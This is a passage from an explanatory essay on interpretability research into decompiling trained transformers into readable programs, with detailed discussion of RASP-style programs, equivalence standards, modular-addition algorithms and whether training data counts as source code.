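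Other programs are correct but odd. The one that computes a running total sets a variable to 884, subtracts each new number from it, and returns 884 minus the result.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, solved 30 from examples, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures all came from extraction. In some, the hidden states were too noisy to fit a grid. In others, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network stored a continuous quantity that MIPS couldn't represent.

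### Transformers that training turns into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained a transformer under the rules that Tracr follows when it compiles a program. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. A typical head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. It looks up which key value goes with the current query value and copies from a single matching position. Each MLP is a lookup table with a few inputs.

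Training normally changes weights in small steps, but a program can't switch gradually from reading one variable to reading another. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option a probability and gradually lower a setting called the temperature until nearly all the probability is on one option. They then keep the most likely option for each choice and use a fixed procedure to convert the result to Python.

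These Transformer Programs scored above 99 per cent on five of the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues used for RASP, with inputs of at most 16 symbols. They scored only 76 per cent on listing symbols by frequency. They also beat a standard transformer of similar size at finding names in news reports. But as inputs grew longer and vocabularies larger, their accuracy fell much faster than that of standard transformers, and in the hardest setting they were more than 50 points behind. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training, because for many tasks it failed to find a perfect program that they could write themselves in the same format.

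The code is easy to run, inspect and step through with an ordinary Python debugger, but not necessarily easy to understand. A program for sorting short strings ran to about 300 lines of partial rules. One of its heads checks for a 1 when the program is filling an early position and for a 4 when it is filling a later one. If that digit is present, the head makes it a more likely output. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading the more complex programs as collections of separate features instead of as one algorithm.

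Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, combined this approach with MIPS's search for formulas. In their Discrete Transformer, variables are plain numbers, attention heads only fetch a number from another position, and small MLPs with two inputs do the arithmetic. After training, the researchers test whether each head fetches from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number nearby, and they fit a formula to each MLP. For the task of telling whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code includes these lines:

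```python
V3 = ((V1 + -0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) + -0.61
output = -0.56 * V3 + 0.17 * V0 + 0.10 * V2 + 0.07 * V1
```

`V0` is the current bit, and `V1` and `V2` both hold the previous one. Multiplying everything out gives roughly `V0 + V1 − 2·V0·V1`, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Software can automatically do the algebra needed to turn the extracted program into this readable version.

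The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Zhang and colleagues also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a falling object's height, which MIPS can't handle. The programs scored only 67 per cent on dividing binary numbers by three and 2 per cent on motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express. They note that heads that fetch one value at a time may need more layers as the text gets longer.

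### Perfect test scores and wrong programs

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retested Friedman and colleagues' method on nine algorithmic tasks. One task is to count how many times each symbol in a list occurs. A trained program got every answer right on a sampled test set, but when given a list of seven 4s, it output 6 at every position.

The extracted code shows why. The program counts the seven copies correctly, but it picks its answer from a list of labels that runs from 1 to 6. The labels come from the training data, which had no example with the answer 7.

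Lee and colleagues then ran a similar model on all 335,922 lists of one to seven symbols from a six-symbol alphabet. It got 42 wrong, or about one in 8,000. In each of those 42 lists, some symbol occurs six or seven times. The researchers added training examples with larger counts and retrained the model from five random starts. All five models got every list right.

This is good evidence that having the code is useful, because the code showed what the problem was and the test score didn't reveal that there was one. The missing label doesn't explain every failure, since some involved a count of six, which did have a label. The example also counts against relying on a sampled score to show that a program is correct, even for inputs this short.

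The scoring method can also hide failures. Earlier work measured the share of individual tokens that were right. A program that ranks symbols by frequency got 83 per cent of tokens right, but only 16 per cent of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75 per cent of tokens and 3 per cent of complete answers.

Lowering the temperature can also change what a network computes. Partway through training, while its choices were still blends of several options, one addition network got every digit of the answer right 90.5 per cent of the time. The Python program extracted from it at that point did so only 14 per cent of the time.

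The ranking programs have more than 2,000 lines each, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes but not the whole algorithm. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program should have answered 4, 3, 1 but answered 4, 4, 1. For the second place, 3 was ahead of 4 by 15.9 points to 15.8. Then the program correctly counted the 4s, which lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 points and the score for 4 by only 1.4.

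### Rewriting an ordinary transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues train small transformers with an unmodified GPT-2-type architecture in the usual way, then translate them into D-RASP. Unlike the original RASP, D-RASP uses softmax, so its attention can spread unevenly over many positions, as it can in a real transformer.

The translation starts from the way the residual stream begins. At position *i*, it is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position:

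`x_i = E·token_i + P·pos_i`

Here `token_i` is a list of zeros with a single 1 for the token at that position, and `pos_i` does the same for the position's number. A head's attention score compares two such sums, `(W_Q·x_i) · (W_K·x_j)`. Multiplying it out gives four terms, for token with token, token with position, position with token and position with position. The first is

`token_iᵀ · (Eᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·E) · token_j`

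The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry shows how strongly one token attends to another. The network's own coordinates cancel out, so rotating the residual stream would leave this matrix unchanged, and it doesn't matter that the coordinates mean nothing by themselves.

Each of the four terms becomes a `select` in D-RASP. The head's output is an average over the selected positions, so it becomes two `aggregate` lines, one for the average of the token lists and one for the average of the position lists. The next layer can compare these new variables with one another and with the old ones, and the translation continues in the same way through the last layer. An MLP becomes a function applied to each position separately.

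Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that depends on everything in it, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues assume that they can replace layer normalisation with a fixed scale without noticeably changing the network's behaviour. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer.

The program is also enormous, at 16,201,616 lines. In a transformer with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, once the MLPs' inputs have been separated. The program starts with two variables and has 2,000 when it reaches the fourth layer. Each of that layer's four heads needs a `select` for every pair of variables, which accounts for 16 million of the lines.

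### From sixteen million lines to three

Most of these lines hardly affect the output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates so that as many as possible shut while the output stays close to the original. They begin with whole groups of lines, so they never have to write out the full program. The same training finds the fixed scales that replace layer normalisation.

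Next, the method tries to replace learned parts with named ones from a library. The library includes matrices such as `k==q`, which selects matching values, and functions such as one that puts a 1 at the largest entry of a list and 0 everywhere else. If no library matrix works, the method looks for a simpler matrix with few entries, all whole numbers. If no library function works, a person has to study the function's inputs and outputs.

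Huang and colleagues judge the result by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program agrees with the network at every position where the network gives an answer. The method produces a range of programs that trade length against accuracy. They count decompilation as a success if any program reaches 90 per cent, and keep the shortest that does.

The networks had one to four layers and were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, at least one network still worked on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and the method decompiled a network for all eight. The other 17 tasks were formal languages, sets of strings that follow a rule. The best networks for 14 of them also worked on longer inputs, and the method decompiled nine of those networks. In these comparisons, it decompiled none of the networks that failed on longer inputs.

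The program with 16,201,616 lines came from a network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. Pruning left three lines, which average all the tokens with equal attention, use each symbol's share as its score, and turn the scores into a prediction. A one-layer network for the same task, whose full program has 56 lines, gave the same three lines.

### Reading a recovered program

Another of the recovered programs handles brackets nested at most four deep. The symbol `a` opens a bracket and `b` closes one. At each position, the network has to list every symbol that could come next, including a marker for the end of the string. With clearer variable names, the program reads:

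```
1. shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. scores = element_wise_op(shares)
3. logits = project(inp=scores, op=(inp==out))
4. allowed = sigmoid(logits)
```

In line 1, the empty brackets after `s` mean that attention weights every position equally, so `shares` holds each symbol's share of the text so far, including the start marker's. Line 2 turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol. Line 3 assigns each score to the symbol with the same name. Line 4 checks each symbol separately and allows it if its score is positive, so several can be allowed at once.

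The rule is all in line 2. Huang and colleagues found that it allows `a` if the share of `a` minus the share of `b` is less than four times the start marker's share. It allows `b` if there are more `a`s than `b`s, and the end marker if there are equally many. For example:

| Text so far | Share of start marker | Share of `a` | Share of `b` | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | `a`, end |
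| `aab` | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | `a`, `b` |
| `aaaa` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | `b` |
| `ab` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | `a`, end |

The start marker's share is the unit for counting, as in Tracr's hand-built parts, but this network learned to count this way from data. In the third row, 4/5 is not less than four times 1/5, so the program doesn't allow a fifth bracket to open.

But as decompiled code, the four lines have an important gap. Line 2 is still the network's own MLP under a new name, and people inferred the rule from its outputs. A programmer would surely have written down four as the maximum depth, but that number doesn't appear anywhere in the code.

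The recovered sorting program also needs some interpretation, but its algorithm is clear. It attends mainly to the numbers in the list that are larger than the one it has just written, and most of all to the smallest of these. A second step picks the number that received the most attention and outputs it next. Lindner and colleagues' compiled sorting network used a counting method instead.

### How a program differs from a circuit

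A circuit usually describes how a network handles inputs of one form. The circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store" connects particular positions in that kind of sentence, so a longer sentence with the names elsewhere would need a different circuit. A program has to work wherever the relevant tokens are. *Decompiling Transformers*, LaCoCo Lab's summary of its own work, presents this as the main advantage of decompiling over searching for circuits.

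To copy a string in which no symbol repeats, a circuit would have to connect the output to every position in the original, because the next symbol could be at any of them. Huang and colleagues' program needs only two `aggregate` operations, which together work as an induction head. Their method recovered the induction head without anyone specifying it in advance.

A program also specifies what each part does, whereas a circuit only shows which parts matter. Two networks can run the same program in different parts of their architecture. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent symbol, pruning left seven different graphs but only one program.

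### What a failed decompilation means

For each task, Huang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings and kept the network that did best on long inputs. This selection is reasonable for testing whether networks that generalise can be decompiled, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a network.

In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the settings for each of the eight algorithmic tasks and trained ten networks per task from different random starts. The method decompiled 56 of the 80 networks, including all ten for sorting but only one of ten for a counting task. It also decompiled two networks for a task on which none of the ten generalised, so the strong link between generalisation and successful decompilation has exceptions.

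The 90 per cent threshold is harder to defend. Huang and colleagues say they chose it by common sense, but a decompiler for ordinary software that gave the wrong behaviour on one input in ten would be useless for most purposes. The measure is strict about each input, because one wrong token in a long answer counts as a mismatch. But Lee and colleagues' program failed on rare inputs despite a perfect score on sampled inputs, and a 90 per cent match allows far more unexpected failures.

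When the method fails, Huang and colleagues regard the failure as a finding about the network, because theory had already suggested that networks without a short RASP program wouldn't generalise. Their training records support this. After 2,200 steps, one network learning to copy strings was 99.2 per cent accurate on training lengths but only 74 per cent on the longest inputs, and the method couldn't decompile it. By step 3,300 the network was almost perfect at every length, and the method succeeded.

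But failure doesn't show that no program exists. If layer normalisation is linear, the theorem guarantees a program for any network, although it may be millions of lines long. The five formal languages on which decompilation failed despite generalisation are the clearest problem. All five networks were perfect at every length, and one language just repeats `abab`, so a very short program behaves exactly as that network does. Those networks relied on layer normalisation, and D-RASP has no operation for it. (Keeping the original normalisation usually didn't help much, though, as most of the graphs were still dense after pruning.)

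A network can also run a short program that doesn't generalise, like the lookup table that Shaw and colleagues described for odd and even counts. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and used the method to match them only on the training lengths. Three could then be decompiled, but match accuracy for the other three stayed near zero with linear normalisation. So a failure to decompile a network is some evidence that its computation is messy, but it may only mean that D-RASP was the wrong language or that the method was trying to match the network on inputs it had never learned to handle.

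### From small networks to language models

In her explainer on Huang and colleagues' work, co-author Aleksandra Bakalova limits the claim to small models and simple tasks. The researchers doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data includes so much grammar and general knowledge. They think it might contain short programs for particular tasks, and note that language models have induction heads.

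*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes a less ambitious approach for real language models. A language model receives a summary of where an attention head attends and writes Python programs to predict the head's attention from the text alone. The researchers keep the programs that predict best on new text. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, with a median overlap between predicted and real attention of up to 70 per cent on simple stories. Replacing the attention of a quarter of the heads with programs increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average.

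This shows that much of the attention in real models follows rules that fit in a short program, but it is still far from decompiling the models. The programs predict which tokens a head attends to but not what it computes from them, and the MLPs are not converted into programs at all. The language model also infers each rule from the head's behaviour rather than its weights, so the rule may fit most texts without being the one the head uses.

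### Proving things about extracted programs

Code has an advantage over a circuit diagram because software for checking programs already exists. Michaud and colleagues rewrote their binary adder in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that it correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. They could also have tested every pair, since there are only about a million.

For small domains, testing every input may be faster than using a solver. Lee and colleagues used the Z3 solver to search for inputs on which a program breaks its specification. On one task, Z3 took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours, so they ran the program on every input of length eight instead.

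Proofs are more useful when they cover inputs of any length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) check programs in C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and give it to an existing checker. The checker can then try to prove, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same strings. No algorithm can do this for every C-RASP program, but on their benchmarks, finding and checking a program took at most 300 seconds in total.

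Jiang and colleagues found their programs by searching for ones that fit example strings, not by decompiling networks. The two approaches could be connected, since Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP without position variables and with rounded numbers can express exactly what C-RASP can.

A proof about an extracted program applies to the network only on inputs where the two agree. This is a small worry with a Transformer Program, because a fixed translation turns the network's final discrete choices into the code. The worry is large with an ordinary transformer. For example, someone could prove that the four-line bracket program never lets a fifth bracket open, but the network might still allow one on some of the inputs where the two disagree.

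## Whether there is one program to recover

Anyone who proves something about an extracted program assumes that the network had a program to extract. A simple argument against this assumption is that decompiling recovers source code, and nobody wrote source code for a trained network, so there is nothing to recover.

Decompiling doesn't give back the source code somebody wrote, even for ordinary software. So the analogy doesn't fail just because nobody wrote source code for a neural network, where training turns an objective directly into weights. Whether the training data and the loss could count as the source is a separate question.

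### A loop and a formula

Here are two ways to add the numbers from 1 to *n*:

```c
int by_loop(int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        sum += i;
    return sum;
}

int by_formula(int n) {
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

In *When compilers surprise you* (Godbolt, 2025), a C++ developer compiles a loop like the first one, which adds the numbers below *v*. The compiler GCC keeps the loop but adds two numbers per round. Another compiler, clang, removes the loop and computes

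`v + (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 − 1`

which simplifies to *v*(*v* − 1)/2. For *v* = 10 it gives 10 + 36 − 1 = 45. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula*, clang does the same when the loop includes its upper limit, as `by_loop` does. A programmer who had written out the formula in clang's form could get the same instructions, and then nobody could tell from the binary which version the source contained. Godbolt's *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025) has a simpler case. Four functions that add two numbers, one with a loop and one that calls itself, all compile to a single `add`.

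Given clang's output, a decompiler would print the formula, which is a good result and arguably easier to understand than the loop. Ghidra will also print C for handwritten machine instructions that never had any C source.

So the argument fails, but the missing source still matters, because without it nobody can check a decompiled network against the original. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, compared 235 decompiled functions with their originals. In one case, the original stores four values in a record and returns nothing, while the decompiled version does arithmetic on addresses and returns a value. They could call the extra return value an error because they had the original.

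Reverse engineering a network, like decompiling a binary, aims to produce a readable program equivalent to the original. Some equivalent program always exists, because anyone can write the weights as long lists of numbers and the architecture as a few loops, but this is no easier to read than the weights. People have found much more readable programs for parts of some trained networks. Olah says that researchers understood the curve detectors in one image classifier well enough to rewrite the whole circuit from scratch. It is still uncertain whether a network has only one readable equivalent program, and how long such a program would be for a whole network.

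### Three strengths of equivalence

Whether there is only one program depends on when two programs count as the same. Researchers use at least three standards:

| Standard | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Same outputs | The answer to every input |
| Same outputs under intervention | Also the answer after one variable takes its value from another input |
| Same intermediate variables | Also every variable at every step |

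The strictest standard requires a rule that translates activations into the program's variables. Running a step of the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the program's step.

A small network shows how the standards differ. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and says whether exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR:

`h1 = ReLU(a + b)`

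`h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)`

`out = h1 − 2·h2`

| *a*, *b* | `h1` | `h2` | `out` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two programs give the same outputs. One is "*a* or *b*, but not both". The other is "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

To test the program "*a* or *b*, but not both", let `h1` above 0.5 mean "*a* or *b*", let `h2` mean "both", and let an output above 0.5 mean yes. On the input 1, 1, replacing `h2` with its value from the input 1, 0 changes the network's output to 2, which means yes. The program also outputs yes when "both" changes from true to false. The network and the program agree on all the other possible swaps too.

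The program "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*" needs a variable that differs between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). But `h1` and `h2` are the same for both, so nothing in the hidden layer can be that variable. Examining the hidden layer therefore rules out this program, which comparing outputs could not do.

`by_loop` and `by_formula` are likewise the same program if we compare their outputs, but not if we compare their intermediate variables, since only `by_loop` has a counter. A compiler only has to preserve what a program does, so it can replace one with the other.

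### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known case of networks that seem to run different programs for the same task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 plus 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles, and the paper describes two ways the networks used these circles.

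The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point midway between the two numbers, somewhere inside the circle:

| Numbers | Answer | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 3 and 10 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
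| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

All pairs whose answer is 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre. These midpoints lie at 15 or 195 degrees, and doubling either angle gives 30 degrees again. But numbers on opposite sides of the dial have their midpoint exactly at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network that Zhong and colleagues tested got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only its main circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

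The two algorithms also give different scores to each candidate answer *c*:

`Clock: cos(w·(a + b − c))`

`Pizza: |cos(w·(a − b)/2)| · cos(w·(a + b − c))`

Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a multiple of it. The extra factor in the Pizza formula makes the network less confident when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. In a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each of three circles, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues concluded that transformers with ordinary attention tend to learn the Clock because it requires multiplying two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. Both kinds of network answered every test sum correctly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers used circles,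 and Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions for later work.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each group of neurons indicates only that the answer is probably in a certain set of numbers, and adding up these signals makes one number stand out. The number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (12 for a clock), which matched what they found in trained networks. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of a search algorithm that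 store their data differently and so compile to different machine code.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper from much the same team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) find that supposed Clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, form the same disc of midpoints as Pizza networks. In both kinds, neurons also respond most strongly when *a* and *b* are close together. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable by the measures they used. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

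This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network represent the sum the same way in the first layer after attention. It may not explain every difference Zhong and colleagues measured. The scores in their Pizza network responded almost identically to small changes in either input, but the scores in their Clock network did not.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a clearly different structure in networks without attention that received *a* and *b* side by side instead of added together. These networks learned a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a separate position for each number. The researchers count the torus and the disc as one family because the disc is a flattened torus. But by the strictest of the three standards they are different programs, since a torus network has a variable for *a* alone, which a disc network lacks because the midpoint is the same whichever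 number comes first.

Sun and Toneva call two descriptions of an algorithm equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The XOR network above implements "*a* or *b*, but not both" and not its rival, so those descriptions aren't equivalent. However, whether two descriptions are equivalent depends on how much detail they include. If a description lists only inputs and outputs, every network that gives the right answers implements it, but if it lists every weight, only an exact copy does. Sun and Toneva argue that a useful definition has to specify the level of detail. I see no way around this for decompiling either, because we can't say how many programs a network runs until we specify the level.

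### Thousands of readings of one small network

Even at a fixed level of description, more than one program may fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed every logic-gate explanation they could find.

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when run alone, and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate programs and searched for neurons that responded to swaps just as the programs' variables would. Both programs passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

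The smaller XOR network shows one source of this ambiguity. `h1` takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.5 it means "*a* or *b*", but with a threshold of 1.5 it means "both". The second reading fails in that network because it leaves nothing to distinguish the inputs 0, 0 and 0, 1. In a network with spare neurons, many such readings can work.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading.

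The problem is smaller for a decompiler than these numbers imply. Many of the 85 circuits may be redundant parts of one network. A binary that contained the same routine twice would still have one correct decompilation, which showed both copies. A decompiler also has to account for the whole network, and each of these circuits leaves some of it out. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to cover all of a network's states. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so very different gates can agree on all of them. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of readings fell, although it levelled off after four functions.

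But redundancy can't explain why one circuit has hundreds of interpretations, or why two programs passed the swap test. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having more than one valid reading of a network may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different things but predict the same results. Having several readings matters more to someone who wants to edit the network, because two readings can match on every output and still give a particular neuron different functions.

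### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can check whether repeated searches find the same circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used the search method ACDC on five Pythia models, looking for circuits for the simple task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. They used five samples of tokens. Four came from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth was a mix in which tokens appeared about as often as in the training data. They ran the search three times for each combination of model and sample, which produced 75 circuits.

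The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that did use different components, and the same tests detected the difference. They conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

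This is reassuring because the disagreement seems to come from the search, not the model. That may not hold generally, though, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the film's main character usually made a model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 activations worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This was much more common when the model was initially unsure.

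Finding several ways to change a network's answer doesn't imply that the network contains several programs. For example, someone cracking Photoshop could change the comparison that checks the serial number or the jump that follows it. Either edit would work, even though Photoshop contains only one check.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the level of an explanation as a hypothesis and testing what stays the same when conditions change. They cite studies in which the algorithm for a task stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. If that is typical, a decompiler is more likely to find one program at the level of algorithms than of neurons.

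### How long the code would be

Olah has suggested that the code recovered from a network might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, and still be understandable to people. Huang and colleagues pruned a literal translation from 16 million lines to three, so the length of such a translation is a poor guide to how long the code has to be.

However, there is a lower limit on the program's size. Suppose a model can give the birth years of a million people. Specifying one year out of 200 takes about 7.6 bits, so unless the years follow a pattern, any program that gives the same answers needs roughly a megabyte just to store the years.

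Even a network that stores no facts isn't guaranteed to be equivalent to a short program. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so together they can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the files that are *n* bits long. Nearly every possible weight file therefore has no description much shorter than itself. Trained networks may well be simpler than this suggests, because training doesn't pick weights at random and many different weights give the same behaviour. Still, nobody has found a short program for recognising handwritten digits or writing English.

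Length is also a poor measure of how hard a program is to understand. A table of a million birth years is long, but anyone can read it. The Linux kernel is manageable because a programmer can study the file system without understanding the graphics drivers. A recovered program of the same length would be much harder to follow if every part depended on all the others.

### Continuous networks and discrete code

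Another objection is that a network's activations vary continuously, while readable code uses discrete values and definite branches, so no readable program could match a network exactly.

Taken literally, this is wrong, because a computer stores every weight and activation with a limited number of bits. A network on a real machine is already discrete. Readable code can also contain arithmetic on fractions, and people understand plenty of numerical algorithms. The objection is much better as a point about simple descriptions. "Double the angle" is a readable summary of a step in the Pizza algorithm, but in one version that Zhong and colleagues give, the network would rely on the approximation

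`cos(2t) ≈ |cos(t)| − |sin(t)|`

At 20 degrees, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.60. The network can still output the right sum, because the correct answer only needs the highest score. A program that doubled the angle correctly would therefore give the same answers as the network, but most of its scores would differ.

The readable version should only have to approximate the network's outputs, because even the same network can give slightly different numbers on two computers that add in different orders and so round differently. One of Olah's colleagues proposed a more practical standard, that the readable version should be able to replace the network without any loss of accuracy.

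That standard is stricter than the 90 per cent match that Huang and colleagues accept, but two programs can both be right 95 per cent of the time and still make different mistakes. Someone who wants to know how a network will fail needs a program that makes the same mistakes as the network, so the program and the network should agree on individual inputs, not just on average scores.

Small differences also add up when a language model writes at length, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a program chose the same token as the model 99.9 per cent of the time, and its mismatches were independent, it would reproduce a 1,000-token answer exactly only about 37 per cent of the time. Many of the other answers might be just as good, but some could differ in ways that matter, and we couldn't tell which from the match rate alone.

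## Whether training data and loss are the real source code

A neural network's developers may already have the source code that someone decompiling it is looking for. *Software 2.0* (Karpathy, 2017) argued that neural networks are a new way of writing software. In the essay's main comparison, quoted by Willison (2022), the source code is usually the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, plus the architecture, which is a rough skeleton of the program. Training compiles the two into a binary, the finished network. Karpathy thought that architectures and training systems were becoming standard, so most of the programming now consisted of collecting, labelling and cleaning data.

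This list should also include the loss, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. With the same photographs and much the same architecture, a network learns to classify pictures if the loss penalises wrong labels, but learns to reconstruct them if the loss penalises inaccurate copies.

Olah also calls the weights a binary, but he compares the training objective to the planning documents and written goals that come before source code. So he thinks there never was any source code, unlike Karpathy, who thinks developers have it.

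Karpathy's comparison has changed. The 2017 essay also describes Software 2.0 as written in the weights, which makes them code as well as binary. By 2025 he had added Software 3.0, in which, according to Circleback's *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, prompts in English are the programs, and the trained model is the computer that runs them. The model can still be a binary in this version, since the Python interpreter is also a binary that runs other people's programs. A prompt is easy to read and edit, but two models can give different answers to the same prompt, and reading it doesn't show how either model produced its answer.

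### What source code is good for

A programmer who has the source of `adder2` can change the 2 to a 3 or rebuild the program after losing the binary. They can read `a + 2` and work out the answer for an input nobody has tried. If the answers are wrong, a debugger can point to the line responsible, because the compiler can save a table matching each instruction to its source line.

Training data and the loss function are good for editing a network, less good for rebuilding it, and poor for explaining its behaviour or finding faults.

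### Rebuilding a network

GCC and clang compile a loop that sums numbers into different instructions, but both versions give the correct sum because the definition of C determines what the loop must compute. A dataset determines only the answers to its own examples. Training also starts from random weights and usually shuffles the examples, and a different random seed can produce a network that behaves differently on inputs outside the dataset. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on the same counting task with the same settings, their method could decompile only one.

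Even the same seed may not give the same weights, because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Chips that split a sum among thousands of small processors may add in a different order between runs or between chip models. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow.

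Developers can avoid much of the variation between training runs by recording the seed, using the same hardware and fixing the order of additions, though this usually makes training slower. C programmers also have to take care if they want a rebuilt binary to match byte for byte, but without that care they still get a program that does the same thing.

The larger problem is that different programs can fit the same training data. Shaw and colleagues trained on strings of up to 20 digits, which fit both a loop that works at any length and a lookup table that fails on 21 ones. Someone who read those strings would probably have expected the loop. More data can rule out the alternatives when the task is small enough, as it did for Lee and colleagues' counting programs, but nobody can collect enough data to do this for English.

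### Editing the data or the weights

Editing the data works, though the kind of edit matters. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer unanswerable questions, such as when AI will take over the world. They used attribution scores to choose 2.5 per cent of the examples in a fine-tuning dataset, changed those examples, and retrained each model.

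When they replaced the answers in these examples with ones that declined to answer, the models declined more often. Answers that encouraged the opposite made the models decline less often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect. But deleting the chosen examples or counting them twice had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. So the scores were useful for choosing which examples to edit, but did not reliably predict the effect of removing one.

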